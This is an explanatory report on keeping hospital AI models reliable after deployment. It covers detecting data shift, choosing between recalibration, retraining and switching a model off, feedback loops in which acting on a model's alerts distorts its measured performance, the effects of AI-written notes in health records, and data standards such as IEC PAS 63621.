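Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, show that different detectors find different changes in the data. They created shifts in public sets of chest X-rays, mammograms and eye photographs. Comparing model outputs worked best when the share of patients with the disease changed. But when the mix of scanners changed in samples of 250 mammography exams, comparing outputs detected only 25% of the shifts, while nearly all the methods that compared image features detected at least 80%.

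The cause also determines the remedy. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 5% of patients have the disease. It flags 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 14% of patients. One month it flags 18%. If sick and healthy patients still look as they did before, the hospital can work out the new disease rate p from

0.18 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p),

which gives p = 10%. This is the reasoning behind the method of Lipton and colleagues, who call such a change label shift.

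A disease that is twice as common makes every flagged patient more likely to have it. The hospital can correct for this by multiplying the odds of each prediction by the ratio of the new odds of disease to the old:

(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.05 / 0.95) = 2.11.

A predicted risk of 10% has odds of 0.111. The correction raises the odds to 0.235, a risk of 19%, which is right if the disease rate really has doubled.

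Now suppose the disease rate is still 5% and the extra flags come from a new scanner that makes images brighter. A patient whose true risk is 10% now gets a prediction of 15%. The same correction would raise it to 27%, further from the true risk. The hospital should instead lower the prediction or adjust the images.

Roschewitz and colleagues propose a way to tell changes in disease rate from other changes in the data without new labels. Their software estimates the new disease rate, then selects reference patients to match that rate. If the images still differ, something other than the disease rate has changed. With 500 recent images, the method correctly identified changes in disease rate 85% of the time on average and changes of scanner 89% of the time. It can't distinguish a new scanner from a new kind of patient, so someone still has to ask the radiology department. The team created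 the test shifts by resampling existing datasets, and real changes may be less clear-cut.

### Choosing a response

When an alarm sounds, staff should first check for a broken input, because retraining on data from a faulty feed would build the fault into the model. If the data are sound, the main options are to recalibrate the model, retrain it or switch it off.

| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
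|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | Patients are still in the right order of risk, but the risks are too high or too low | It can disguise a faulty input |
| Retrain on a schedule | Change is steady and outcomes arrive quickly | Errors build up between updates |
| Retrain on an alarm | Change is rare or abrupt | The monitor misses a harmful shift or reacts to a harmless one |
| Switch off | Errors could be dangerous and the cause is unknown | Patients lose the model's benefit |

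Recalibration adjusts the predictions without changing how the model weighs its inputs. The usual form is

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds,

where log-odds are the logarithm of a risk divided by one minus that risk. Changing only a raises or lowers every prediction, which suits a changed disease rate. A b below 1 also pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. Either way, with b above zero the patients stay in the same order. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, about a heart complication of Kawasaki disease in children, used the first kind because the complication occurred in 2.4% of patients in one city and 9.7% in another. Hospitals also need to review their decision thresholds after such a change, according to *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023).

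If the links between inputs and outcome have changed, recalibration isn't enough, and developers have to re-estimate some or all of the model, as *Learning from drops* explains. This takes more data than recalibration. Ma, Jia and Zhang found in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* that changing only *a* was more reliable than refitting the whole model when they had few recent outcomes. They recommend the simplest update that fixes the problem.

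Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, tested retraining schedules on 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. Their model estimates each child's chance of admission. Adding up these chances gives a forecast of the beds needed that day. If three children have chances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the forecast is 1.2 beds.

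| Retraining | Average AUROC | Average daily error in beds |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining and took a quarter of the computing. By 2024, the model that was never retrained was wrong by 10.6 beds a day, in a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day from the emergency department. Its AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration, had fallen only from 0.852 to 0.799. Retraining every six months worked slightly better than retraining every three, probably because an update helps most when it happens to follow a change.

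This was also a simulation. The task suits frequent retraining because the hospital knows within a day or so whether it admitted a child, whereas outcomes such as death within a year come too late for monthly updates. Retraining also relies on outcomes that using the model may have changed.

Updating a model only when monitoring raises an alarm can reduce the number of updates. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises work by Davis and colleagues on kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, their monitoring system prompted one retraining and two recalibrations. The updated model was better calibrated than the original, which overestimated the risk.

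At the other extreme, a model can update with every new patient. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, warn that a patient whose condition hasn't changed could then get a different risk from one day to the next. But they also describe the drawback of waiting to update. EuroSCORE, which predicts patients' risk from heart surgery, soon became outdated as results improved, and its replacement came 13 years after the original.

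*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) proposes recalibrating an imaging model automatically, without labels, after a change of scanner or image software. Such changes can alter a model's clinical performance even when its AUROC stays the same. Automatic recalibration acts quickly, but the worked example shows the danger if the disease rate has changed rather than the scanner or software.

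Switching the model off is the safest response to a change in its data when nobody yet knows the cause. *dashi* (2026), which describes software for analysing data shifts, lists temporarily freezing automated decision support as one response to an abrupt change. A hospital needs to decide in advance what staff will use instead, such as an older risk score or a checklist. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* calls for "stop rules" and named owners, and notes that many institutions have no sustainable monitoring. Interviews in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* suggest that it is often unclear who should respond to an alarm.

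### False alarms

Frequent testing produces false alarms even if nothing changes. In the Toronto simulation, which ran for about 550 days, a daily test that treats p-values below 0.05 as alarms would go off by chance on about 28 days. A limit of 0.01, which worked best in the study, would reduce this to five or six. The false alarms would tend to cluster, because successive 14-day windows share 13 days of patients.

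Stricter thresholds also delay real alarms. *KAISEN* (2026) introduced 48 shifts into data for clinical risk models. Its monitor detected 40 of them after an average of 2.5 windows, or about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of the three random samples of patients, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another, so a threshold that works for one group of patients can be wrong for the next. In a smaller test, stricter thresholds increased the average delay from 1.25 windows to 5.25. The strictest threshold gave no false alarms, but the faulty model would have kept scoring patients for much longer before it was detected.

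Newer monitors try to avoid this trade-off by testing for more specific changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents one that accumulates evidence about calibration and limits false alarms however long it runs. It can miss brief changes, and it also raises an alarm if calibration improves. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that tests whether the model's errors have become excessive, which is closer to what a hospital wants to know. A harmless shift should therefore not set it off.

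### Records that language models read

A language model can read a patient's whole record, including free text, so range checks cover little of its input. It may also write in the same record. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that 28 physicians at a European hospital used for a month, mostly to summarise records, find information and draft notes. Once a physician files such a draft, a model may later read it as part of the record.

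In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how AI-written text in a patient's record affects the language models that read it. They took 300 hospital admissions from before AI-written notes were in use and inserted AI summaries of the earlier notes. Other language models then wrote an account of each hospital stay. When the summaries made up half of the record, an AI judge rated the main model's accounts 0.47 points less accurate on a five-point scale than when the same amount of text came from snippets of the clinicians' own notes.

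The loss was about half as large as the normal variation between repeated runs, so nobody would notice it in a single account. But all seven models tested produced accounts that matched the doctors' versions less closely. Copied notes that an AI had reworded without changing the content did no measurable harm, so the problem was the content of the summaries rather than their style.

In a second experiment, the team added a diagnosis that the record did not support, worded as a possibility. The main model repeated it in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main disease, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Standard quality scores did not detectably change. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 cases and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were truly unsupported. The model had repeated seven of those 14, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely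 to cause unnecessary tests or a change in care. The sample is small, and real AI notes may contain fewer or different errors.

AI rewriting can also remove facts. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) found that models kept only 31% of the facts when they rewrote long notes of one kind in a single pass. Rewriting the notes in sections kept 79% but slightly reduced accuracy. Some models also confused blood pressure with breathing rate.

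Hospitals can run the planted-diagnosis test on copies of their own records before they let a model read them. They can also check each diagnosis a model outputs against the patient's test results and treatment, and send unsupported ones to a clinician. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) explores using language models to find errors in notes, and cites a benchmark on which leading models of the time struggled. A diagnosis worded as a possibility is particularly hard to catch because it need not contradict anything else in the record. To judge it, the software or clinician needs to know who or what wrote it and on what evidence, so hospitals have to label AI-written text when staff file it.

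## Clinical feedback and how a model's use changes later data

Hospitals learn about a model's errors when staff correct its output, dismiss its alerts or report an incident, and when records later show which patients fell ill. Each of these sources misses some errors, and the model's advice can change the outcomes that would have exposed its mistakes.

### Corrections and overrides

*A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) describes the University of Pennsylvania health system's software for detecting fatty liver in abdominal CT scans, most of which doctors ordered for other reasons. The software outlines the liver and spleen, measures how bright each appears, and sends the outlines back as coloured overlays on the scan. A radiologist can check the outlines quickly, and the measurements enter the report only if the radiologist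 inserts them with a dictation command. Radiologists can give feedback through an online form, staff meet weekly to discuss problems, and the software logs every transfer.

Over 60 days, 3,178 scans had a suitable billing code. The software analysed 991 of them, after rejecting many others for unsuitable slices. The logs showed that it delivered results for only 784 of the 991 (79%) because network connections had failed in batches. The team now restarts the server on a schedule. The paper gives no count of comments from radiologists. They could care for their patients without the result, so they had little reason to fill in a form when an overlay was missing.

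A radiologist who sees a bad outline can leave the measurement out of the report. This protects the patient, but the record doesn't show whether the radiologist rejected the outline or forgot the command to include the measurement. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend regularly checking a random sample of outlines and tracking totals such as the share of patients with fatty liver. That share was about 6%, close to the 6.2% in an earlier study. The agreement is reassuring, although errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

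Overrides are just as hard to interpret. Staff who receive too many unspecific alerts start to override them or switch them off, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. Suppose a ward gets 100 alerts in a shift, 20 of them correct and evenly spread, and the nurses read the first 50 and dismiss the rest unread. Ten of the unread alerts would be correct. Developers who treat every dismissed alert as a false alarm would then train the model not to alert staff to ten patients who needed help.

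Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) point out in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that users may notice a tool is failing before a performance monitor detects it. Users can also tell developers when an accurate tool has stopped being useful, which accuracy scores don't measure.

### Outcomes and the confirming test

A hospital knows the outcome only for patients whom somebody tested or followed up, so its records can overstate a model's sensitivity. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a model flags 100 people, including 30 of the 50. Doctors give the confirming test to everyone the model flagged and to 45 of the other 900. If those 45 are typical of the 900, they include one of the 20 cases the model missed. The records then show 31 cases, of which the model found 30, so its sensitivity appears to be 97% when it is actually 60%.

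If doctors chose the 45 at random, the hospital can correct the estimate. Each of them represents 20 unflagged patients, so the one case found counts as 20 cases, and the estimated sensitivity is 30/50. In practice, doctors test the unflagged patients who look ill. If they found ten cases that way, the same correction would count them as 200 and make the model look far worse than it is.

Radiology reports can substitute for outcomes and are available sooner. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from reports, and software compares them with an imaging model's predictions. Local administrators inspect the cases where the two differ and send back the verified answer. The system is subject to the errors common to all labels taken from reports. It also doesn't flag a fracture that both the radiologist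 and the model missed, so nobody inspects it. Both are more likely to miss the same fracture if the radiologist saw the model's output before writing the report.

### Incident reports

ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 it extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors by AI tools, including errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they believe a device is hazardous, they notify the manufacturer and may publish an alert, according to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*.

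ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are percentages of respondents, not of AI outputs, so they don't give an error rate. The share who were unsure is more informative, because many respondents are responsible for knowing about errors.

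To report an error, someone has to recognise it, know where to send the report and feel safe sending it. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care* (2026), a list of the year's ten main patient safety concerns, ranks poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth and a culture of blame eighth. HIT Consultant (2026) notes in its coverage of the list that a culture of blame discourages staff from reporting near misses.

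Suppose a hospital's AI tools produce 1,000 wrong outputs in a year, and staff notice 300 and report 5% of those, or 15. If a training campaign raises the reporting rate to 10%, the hospital receives 30 reports, although the tools are no worse. Staff are also likely to report easily seen errors, such as a wrong drug in a drafted note, more often than findings that the software left out. Reports are therefore better for discovering kinds of failure than for measuring how common failures are.

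Measuring performance directly would fill part of this gap. In November 2026 ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said the FDA had contracted the organization to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part, but Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value and named no hospitals. He also said the network had begun to receive reports about AI.

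Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before they install a tool, who has the authority to stop it. He also doubted that a nominal human check offers much protection. A hospital that requires a doctor to look at each X-ray still doesn't know how often doctors catch the software's serious errors, so it has to audit the doctors' checks as well.

### A correct warning that looks wrong

A feedback loop occurs when a model's predictions lead people to make decisions that affect the data later used to train or test it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient will be readmitted to hospital. The prediction leads to a follow-up appointment, the patient stays well, and the prediction turns out to be false.

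Acting on a model's alerts can greatly change its measured performance. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients on a ward, 100 would have a dangerous drop in blood pressure under usual care. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors give extra treatment in response to the alerts and prevent 40 of the 80 drops.

| Measure | If nobody had acted on the alerts | In the hospital's records |
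|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients whose pressure fell | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Unflagged patients whose pressure fell | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity | 87% | 83% |
| Share of flagged patients whose pressure fell | 40% | 20% |

The model appears to have deteriorated because its warnings worked. If the treatment had prevented all 80 falls in blood pressure, measured sensitivity would have been zero. Recalibrating the model to these records would halve the predicted risks of the flagged patients. Some would then drop below the alert threshold, doctors would stop giving them the extra treatment, and the falls would return.

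*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect with a published model that uses health records. In the simulation, some flagged patients received extra treatment, which sometimes worked. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUROC dropped sharply, although the model and its predictions had not changed. In another simulation, when the share of treated patients rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the measured share of flagged patients who had the outcome was off by about 65%.

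The unflagged patients provide a way to correct this. If the model influences care only through its alerts, their outcomes stay the same, as the second row of the table shows. Ansari and colleagues combine those outcomes with an estimate of how far the model lowered the overall rate:

sensitivity = 1 − P(D | no alert) × P(no alert) / (P(D) − CE).

P(D) is the recorded rate of the outcome, here 60 in 1,000, or 0.06. CE is the model's effect on that rate. Suppose the share of patients who receive treatment rose from 10% to 26% after the model's launch, and treatment lowers a patient's risk by 25 percentage points on average. CE is then −0.25 × 0.16 = −0.04, so the rate without the model would have been 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. Unflagged patients who have the outcome make up 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02 of all patients. Sensitivity is therefore 1 − 0.02 / 0.10 = 80%, which is the true figure.

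The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so treatment can look less helpful in the records than it is. If the analysts had estimated a benefit of 10 points instead of 25, the corrected sensitivity would be 74%. Analysts can adjust for the factors that influenced doctors' treatment decisions, but they can't test whether they have included all of them. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not suit a sepsis model that scores the same patient repeatedly.

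### A gloomy prediction that comes true

When a prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment, it can cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with ECMO, a demanding treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In its hypothetical example, doctors don't offer ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model puts the chance at 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so none of them gets ECMO and more die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, the predicted chance falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the records can't show this because none of them received it.

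A model can score better on the usual tests when its use harms patients. Suppose a model sorts 200 patients into 100 at high risk, of whom 60 would die under usual care, and 100 at low risk, of whom 30 would die. The AUROC is 0.65. Doctors then withhold a useful treatment from the high-risk group, and 80 patients in that group die. The AUROC rises to 0.75 because the two groups' death rates now differ more, even though 20 more people have died.

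*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows mathematically which models can do harm while still separating high-risk from low-risk patients well. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated before and after its introduction is useless for making decisions. If a predicted risk of 60% was right under the old care and is still right under the new, using the model has not changed the outcomes. In the example, a calibration check would show that 80% had died instead of the predicted 60%. Raising the prediction to 80% would restore calibration but give doctors an even stronger reason to withhold treatment.

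When a patient is in a coma after cardiac arrest and tests suggest severe brain damage, the doctors and family may decide to withdraw life support. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, point out that the patient then dies whether the test was right or wrong. Suppose 100 patients have a bad test result and ten of them would have recovered with continued treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, every patient dies and the test appears never to have been wrong. After a good result, treatment continues, so a mistake becomes visible.

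These hidden errors can carry over to a new test even if doctors never see its result. Mertens and colleagues describe a study in which the treating doctors don't see the new test's result and base their decisions on an older test. If the older test wrongly predicts a poor outcome and the patient dies because of the resulting decision, the researchers count the death as evidence for a new test that made the same mistake. One established test, which measures the brain's response to nerve signals, has an estimated false positive rate of 7.7%. A review found that only 9 of 73 studies reported hiding test results from the treating doctors.

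Some models' alerts can also affect their own later scores. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns of feedback loops in models that use vital-sign checks as an input. If a model gives higher scores to patients who are checked often, an alert that prompts a nurse to check every hour will raise the patient's next score, even if the patient is no worse.

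### Building new models on changed records

Developers often retrain or build models on records that earlier models have influenced. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) estimated the damage using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They simulated the use of models, varying how often doctors followed the models' advice and how well the treatment worked. For the first two situations below, they fixed sensitivity at 90%.

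| Simulated situation | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% specificity |
| A hospital uses a model for acute kidney injury, then builds one that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

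If the losses after retraining are in percentage points, they mean 90 to 390 more false alarms for every 1,000 survivors. This is probably because the records now include patients who looked as ill as those who died but survived because doctors acted. The retrained model separates the two groups less well, so it flags more survivors when set to catch 90% of deaths.

The second situation is the most worrying for developers, because a team could train its first model on a hospital's records without knowing that another tool had already changed the patients' care. Many records may already have this problem. According to a figure cited by He and colleagues, 71% of nonfederal US acute care hospitals used predictive AI linked to their records in 2024.

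Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every situation. The ranges they report are wide, and a hospital can't easily tell where it falls within them because it seldom knows in advance how closely doctors will follow a model or how much the treatment will help. They simulated only models that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of data, so their figures may not apply to imaging or language models.

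There is less evidence from working hospitals. In 2026, Ansari and colleagues still found little attention to how models perform after launch, and their own results came from simulations. Davis and colleagues followed two models in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, but their results mainly show how hard it is to identify a cause.

One of the two, LACE+, predicts readmission within 30 days. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no clear trend for two and a half years and may then have started to fall. Davis and colleagues note that a fall could mean better care or worse predictions. The count left out patients readmitted to other hospitals.

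The other model, VSAIL, predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the typical monthly figure rose to 136 because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, the figure was still about 22. Without a record of where staff used the model, the change would have looked like a sharp drop in performance.

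### Training on records that AI wrote

Predictive models change records indirectly, by affecting patients' care, whereas language models write part of the record. He et al. tested the effect of such text by training four successive models, each only on its predecessor's reports. They started with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on 216,307 real radiology reports. Each successor was a fresh copy of GPT-2, so any decline came from the text rather than from repeated training of one model.

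The reports' vocabulary shrank from 12,078 different words to about 200. With 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients, a larger model, Qwen3-8B, increased its vocabulary from 11,195 words to 37,456. But the new words were mostly irrelevant, and the terms that doctors use to classify glaucoma became 78.5% rarer. A hospital that judged quality by the number of different words would have mistaken this change for an improvement.

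He et al. also trained a model to write reports from 9,781 chest X-rays. Each later generation of the model was trained on the same real images, but with reports written by the previous generation. The share of reports that listed no acute findings despite serious disease rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. By the last generation, only 0.9% of the reports were unique, so using real images was not enough to keep the reports specific to each patient.

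The rate of false reassurance is less certain than the loss of variety. In one of the paper's analyses, the last model reported a collapsed lung in 95.2% of images, but in another it detected only 30% of collapsed lungs. These figures are hard to reconcile. One possible explanation is that software counted phrases such as "no pneumothorax" as positive findings, which would affect any measure that relied on it.

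Two physicians then edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were fit for use. They had to rewrite 57% of the text from the first generation, 65% from the next, and 88% on average from the last two. The first generation was trained on real summaries, so the tool already performed poorly before any AI-written text entered its training data.

The experiment is a worst case, because each generation learned only from synthetic text. The models were also much smaller than the language models that hospitals use now. He and colleagues tested less extreme mixtures with 5,000 radiology reports per generation. The table gives each final model's perplexity on real reports, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

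| Training data for each generation | Perplexity after four generations |
|---|---|
| Real reports only (the starting model) | About 5.4 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 25% real, with quality filtering | 8.1 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| Synthetic only | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |

Using even a quarter real text prevented most of the loss. Adding more synthetic text did not help, but the results varied too much between tests to show that it did harm. The quality filter kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones, and favoured unusual real reports to preserve rare conditions. The filter barely changed perplexity but more than doubled the vocabulary, from 43 words to 93.

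A vocabulary of 93 words is still far too small for a radiology report, so a model trained on text that is one-quarter real could follow real reports fairly well and still write almost nothing but stock phrases. The remedies seem to work better for images. When a chest X-ray generator was trained only on synthetic images, the share of male patients rose from 53% to about 70%, but it stayed at 52.6% when half the training images were real.

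### Logging use and marking AI text

Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record model use to keep predictive modelling viable. A useful log would hold each prediction, its time, the model version, whether staff saw the result, and what treatment followed. Software can record most of this automatically, but recording why a doctor acted is much harder. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) notes that recording the treatments a model prompts is often impractical, especially in British healthcare settings that lack the digital systems for it.

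A log doesn't show what would have happened without the model. Dropping every patient whose care the model influenced would remove most of the high-risk patients from the training data. Ansari and colleagues warn that adding treatment as a model input can make things worse, because doctors treat the sickest patients and the model may learn that treatment raises the risk. Any correction still requires the log, so whoever trains the next model needs to receive it with the data.

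He and colleagues recommend permanent tags on AI-written text. Tags would let developers exclude such text or limit its share. A yes-or-no tag is too crude, however, because it would be the same for a note that a doctor rewrote and one that a doctor signed unread. Keeping the original draft with the signed note would let developers measure how much the doctor changed. The tag must also stay with the text when a doctor copies it into another note.

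He and colleagues also want clinicians to confirm AI-written documents before patients receive them. They argue that informal review is too weak because fluent text can hide serious errors. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because the two physicians were told to correct each summary until it was acceptable.

### An untouched comparison group

The most direct way to find out what would have happened without a model is to withhold its output for randomly chosen patients. If the ward in the earlier example did this for 500 of its next 10,000 patients, about 50 of them would have a fall in blood pressure under usual care. The model would have flagged about 40 of these, giving an estimated sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 91%. For an outcome that affects only 2% of patients, the group would contain about ten cases, too few to distinguish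 a good model from a mediocre one.

Withholding alerts from the group also exposes patients to avoidable harm. In the example, the alerts prevented 40 falls in blood pressure per 1,000 patients, so withholding them from 500 people would allow about 20 preventable falls. Ansari and colleagues call this arrangement a perpetual randomised trial and warn that it becomes harder to justify as the model becomes part of standard care. The ethical case for it is strongest early on, when nobody knows whether the model helps.

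Hospitals could instead pause the treatment that follows an alert. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) explain in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that this is hard to organise, because the hospital may have to furlough or reassign the staff who provide the treatment. Comparing treated and untreated patients in ordinary records doesn't work well either, because many hospitals treat everyone above a fixed score, so no similar untreated patients exist.

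In a randomised trial of the treatment, the control group shows how the model performs when nobody intervenes. Trials are expensive, so Chen and colleagues looked for a way to use the treated group too. Averaging the AUROC of the two groups can favour the wrong model. Treated patients who still suffer the outcome are often those whom the treatment doesn't help, so a model that happens to give them high scores looks better than it is.

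The method uses the control group to estimate each treated patient's risk without treatment, then weights the patient by that risk. Suppose a patient's untreated risk is 30% and the average is 10%. The patient counts 0.30 / 0.10 = 3 times in the group that would have had the outcome without treatment, and 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78 times in the group that would not. A second set of weights uses the estimated effect of the treatment, and the method averages the two results. In tests on simulated and real data, it chose the better model more reliably than evaluation on the control group alone did.

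Researchers can use a design called regression discontinuity to study the effect of acting on a prediction without withholding predictions or care for the study. If doctors treat every patient with a predicted risk above 10%, patients at 9.9% and 10.1% are almost alike except for the treatment, so researchers can compare their outcomes. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this design to models that developers update during use. In its example, a patient with a 12% risk might receive treatment early in a study but not later, when the threshold has risen to 15%. The design fails if clinicians change the inputs to push a patient over the threshold. It measures whether acting on the prediction helps patients near the threshold, so researchers learn little from it about the model's sensitivity across all patients.

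A trial can compare whole hospital units that use a model with units that don't. In preliminary results from the CONCERN trial, which randomly assigned clusters of patients, an early warning system reduced deaths by 35.6%. Such trials show whether a model helps, whereas comparing outcomes before and after its launch can't, because other things change too. But these trials can take years, and *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* points out that the model may be out of date by the end. The same article discusses models that predict a patient's outcome both with and without a treatment. These avoid the feedback loop in principle, but they need trial data or strong assumptions about why doctors chose the treatment.

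For coma patients, a comparison group would mean continuing life support for people who are credibly predicted to have a terrible outcome. Mertens and colleagues argue that the duty to the patient usually rules this out. Researchers can still learn from cases in which treatment continued for other reasons, which have shown that even the most reliable tests sometimes wrongly predict a poor outcome. These patients are unlikely to be typical, so the error rate among them is only a rough guide. Mertens and colleagues also advise researchers to allow for the known errors of older tests when evaluating a new one, and to be wary of quoting a precise false positive rate.

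### Keeping human-written records

He and colleagues propose that every retraining include a minimum share of text that people wrote and checked. They favour at least 50% to 75%, though the right share probably depends on the task and the size of the model. Hospitals could store notes from before AI scribes arrived, but those notes would lack new drugs and diseases, and a model trained mainly on them would learn outdated practice.

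A hospital therefore also needs a supply of new notes written without AI. If it relies on doctors who dislike the software, the notes will cover only those doctors' patients, who may differ from other patients. Asking all doctors to write a small random sample of notes themselves would avoid this and provide a benchmark for the AI-written notes, but doctors would have to do some of the typing that the scribes were meant to spare them.

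Human-written notes still reflect the effects of predictive models on patients. A doctor may accurately describe a patient who stayed well because of an alert, but a model trained on that note will still underestimate the patient's risk. These notes also contain copied passages and billing diagnoses, so they need the same checks as any other training data.

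## Standards, laws and frameworks for the whole chain

Different people run the checks described so far. A laboratory knows when it changes an instrument, a hospital's engineers know how they convert the results, and a manufacturer knows which data it used to train its model. Each can do careful work without telling the others. Standards and laws could require them to share this information, but most current ones deal mainly with the manufacturer, and the strictest data rules do not yet apply to medical devices.

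### What an end-to-end arrangement contains

In the earlier example, a new laboratory analyser reads creatinine 10% too high, an error that checks on single patients can't detect. Suppose the hospital uses these results in a model that predicts kidney failure.

To catch the change, somebody has to be responsible for the handover from the laboratory to the model. Before the switch, the laboratory manager would tell this person, who would decide whether the new results may go into the model.

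The owner needs acceptance criteria, which are conditions set in advance that the data have to meet. For example, the laboratory could run 200 blood samples on both machines, and the owner could accept the new results if they differ by less than 3% on average. The sample also has to be large enough to show whether the data meet the limit. Suppose a developer accepts a dataset only if fewer than 5% of its labels are wrong, and an expert finds 3 errors among 100 labels. The 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the dataset could easily be over the limit. With 30 errors among 1,000 labels, the interval is about 2.0% to 4.3%, and the developer can accept the dataset.

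Records let staff trace a fault to its source. If nobody reports the new analyser and doctors notice strange predictions two months later, the hospital needs the date of the switch, the version of the conversion code and the inputs behind each prediction to work out which patients received a wrong risk estimate.

The last element is a stop rule, which specifies who may switch the model off, which result triggers the shutdown and what the wards will use instead.

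A handover between organisations needs a written agreement covering these duties, because a hospital, for example, can't give orders to a manufacturer's engineers.

### Voluntary standards for developers

*Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (IEC PAS 63621) is the closest text to a life-cycle standard for medical AI data. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published this specification in March 2026. It covers the data that a manufacturer uses to train, test or validate a model.

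The process runs from data requirements and planning through acquisition, development and provisioning to decommissioning, when the manufacturer retires the data. During planning, the manufacturer chooses the data characteristics that matter for the device's purpose and patients, sets acceptance criteria for them and gives its reasons. An annex describes 17 characteristics, including accuracy, completeness, traceability and representativeness. The manufacturer checks every dataset against the criteria before using it.

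The most useful rules cover failed checks. The manufacturer has to find out whether the fault lay in the data, in the process that produced them or in its own requirements, and document the answer. In the earlier example, software turned specific biopsy codes into vaguer ones. A manufacturer that only removed the affected patients would find the same fault in the next delivery, while analysing the process would lead it to the software.

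The specification also uses the term "data of unknown provenance" for data without adequate records of their collection. The term fits the stroke and diabetes datasets from Kaggle.

The specification's main weakness is that it defines data quality as the ability of data to meet the manufacturer's own requirements. One company could accept 2% wrong labels and another 15%, and both could conform if each explained its choice and met its own limit. The specification also lets each company decide who does what. It covers only the data for building and testing a model, so it requires nothing of the hospital with the new analyser. Following it is voluntary, and the IEC automatically withdraws specifications of this type after four years.

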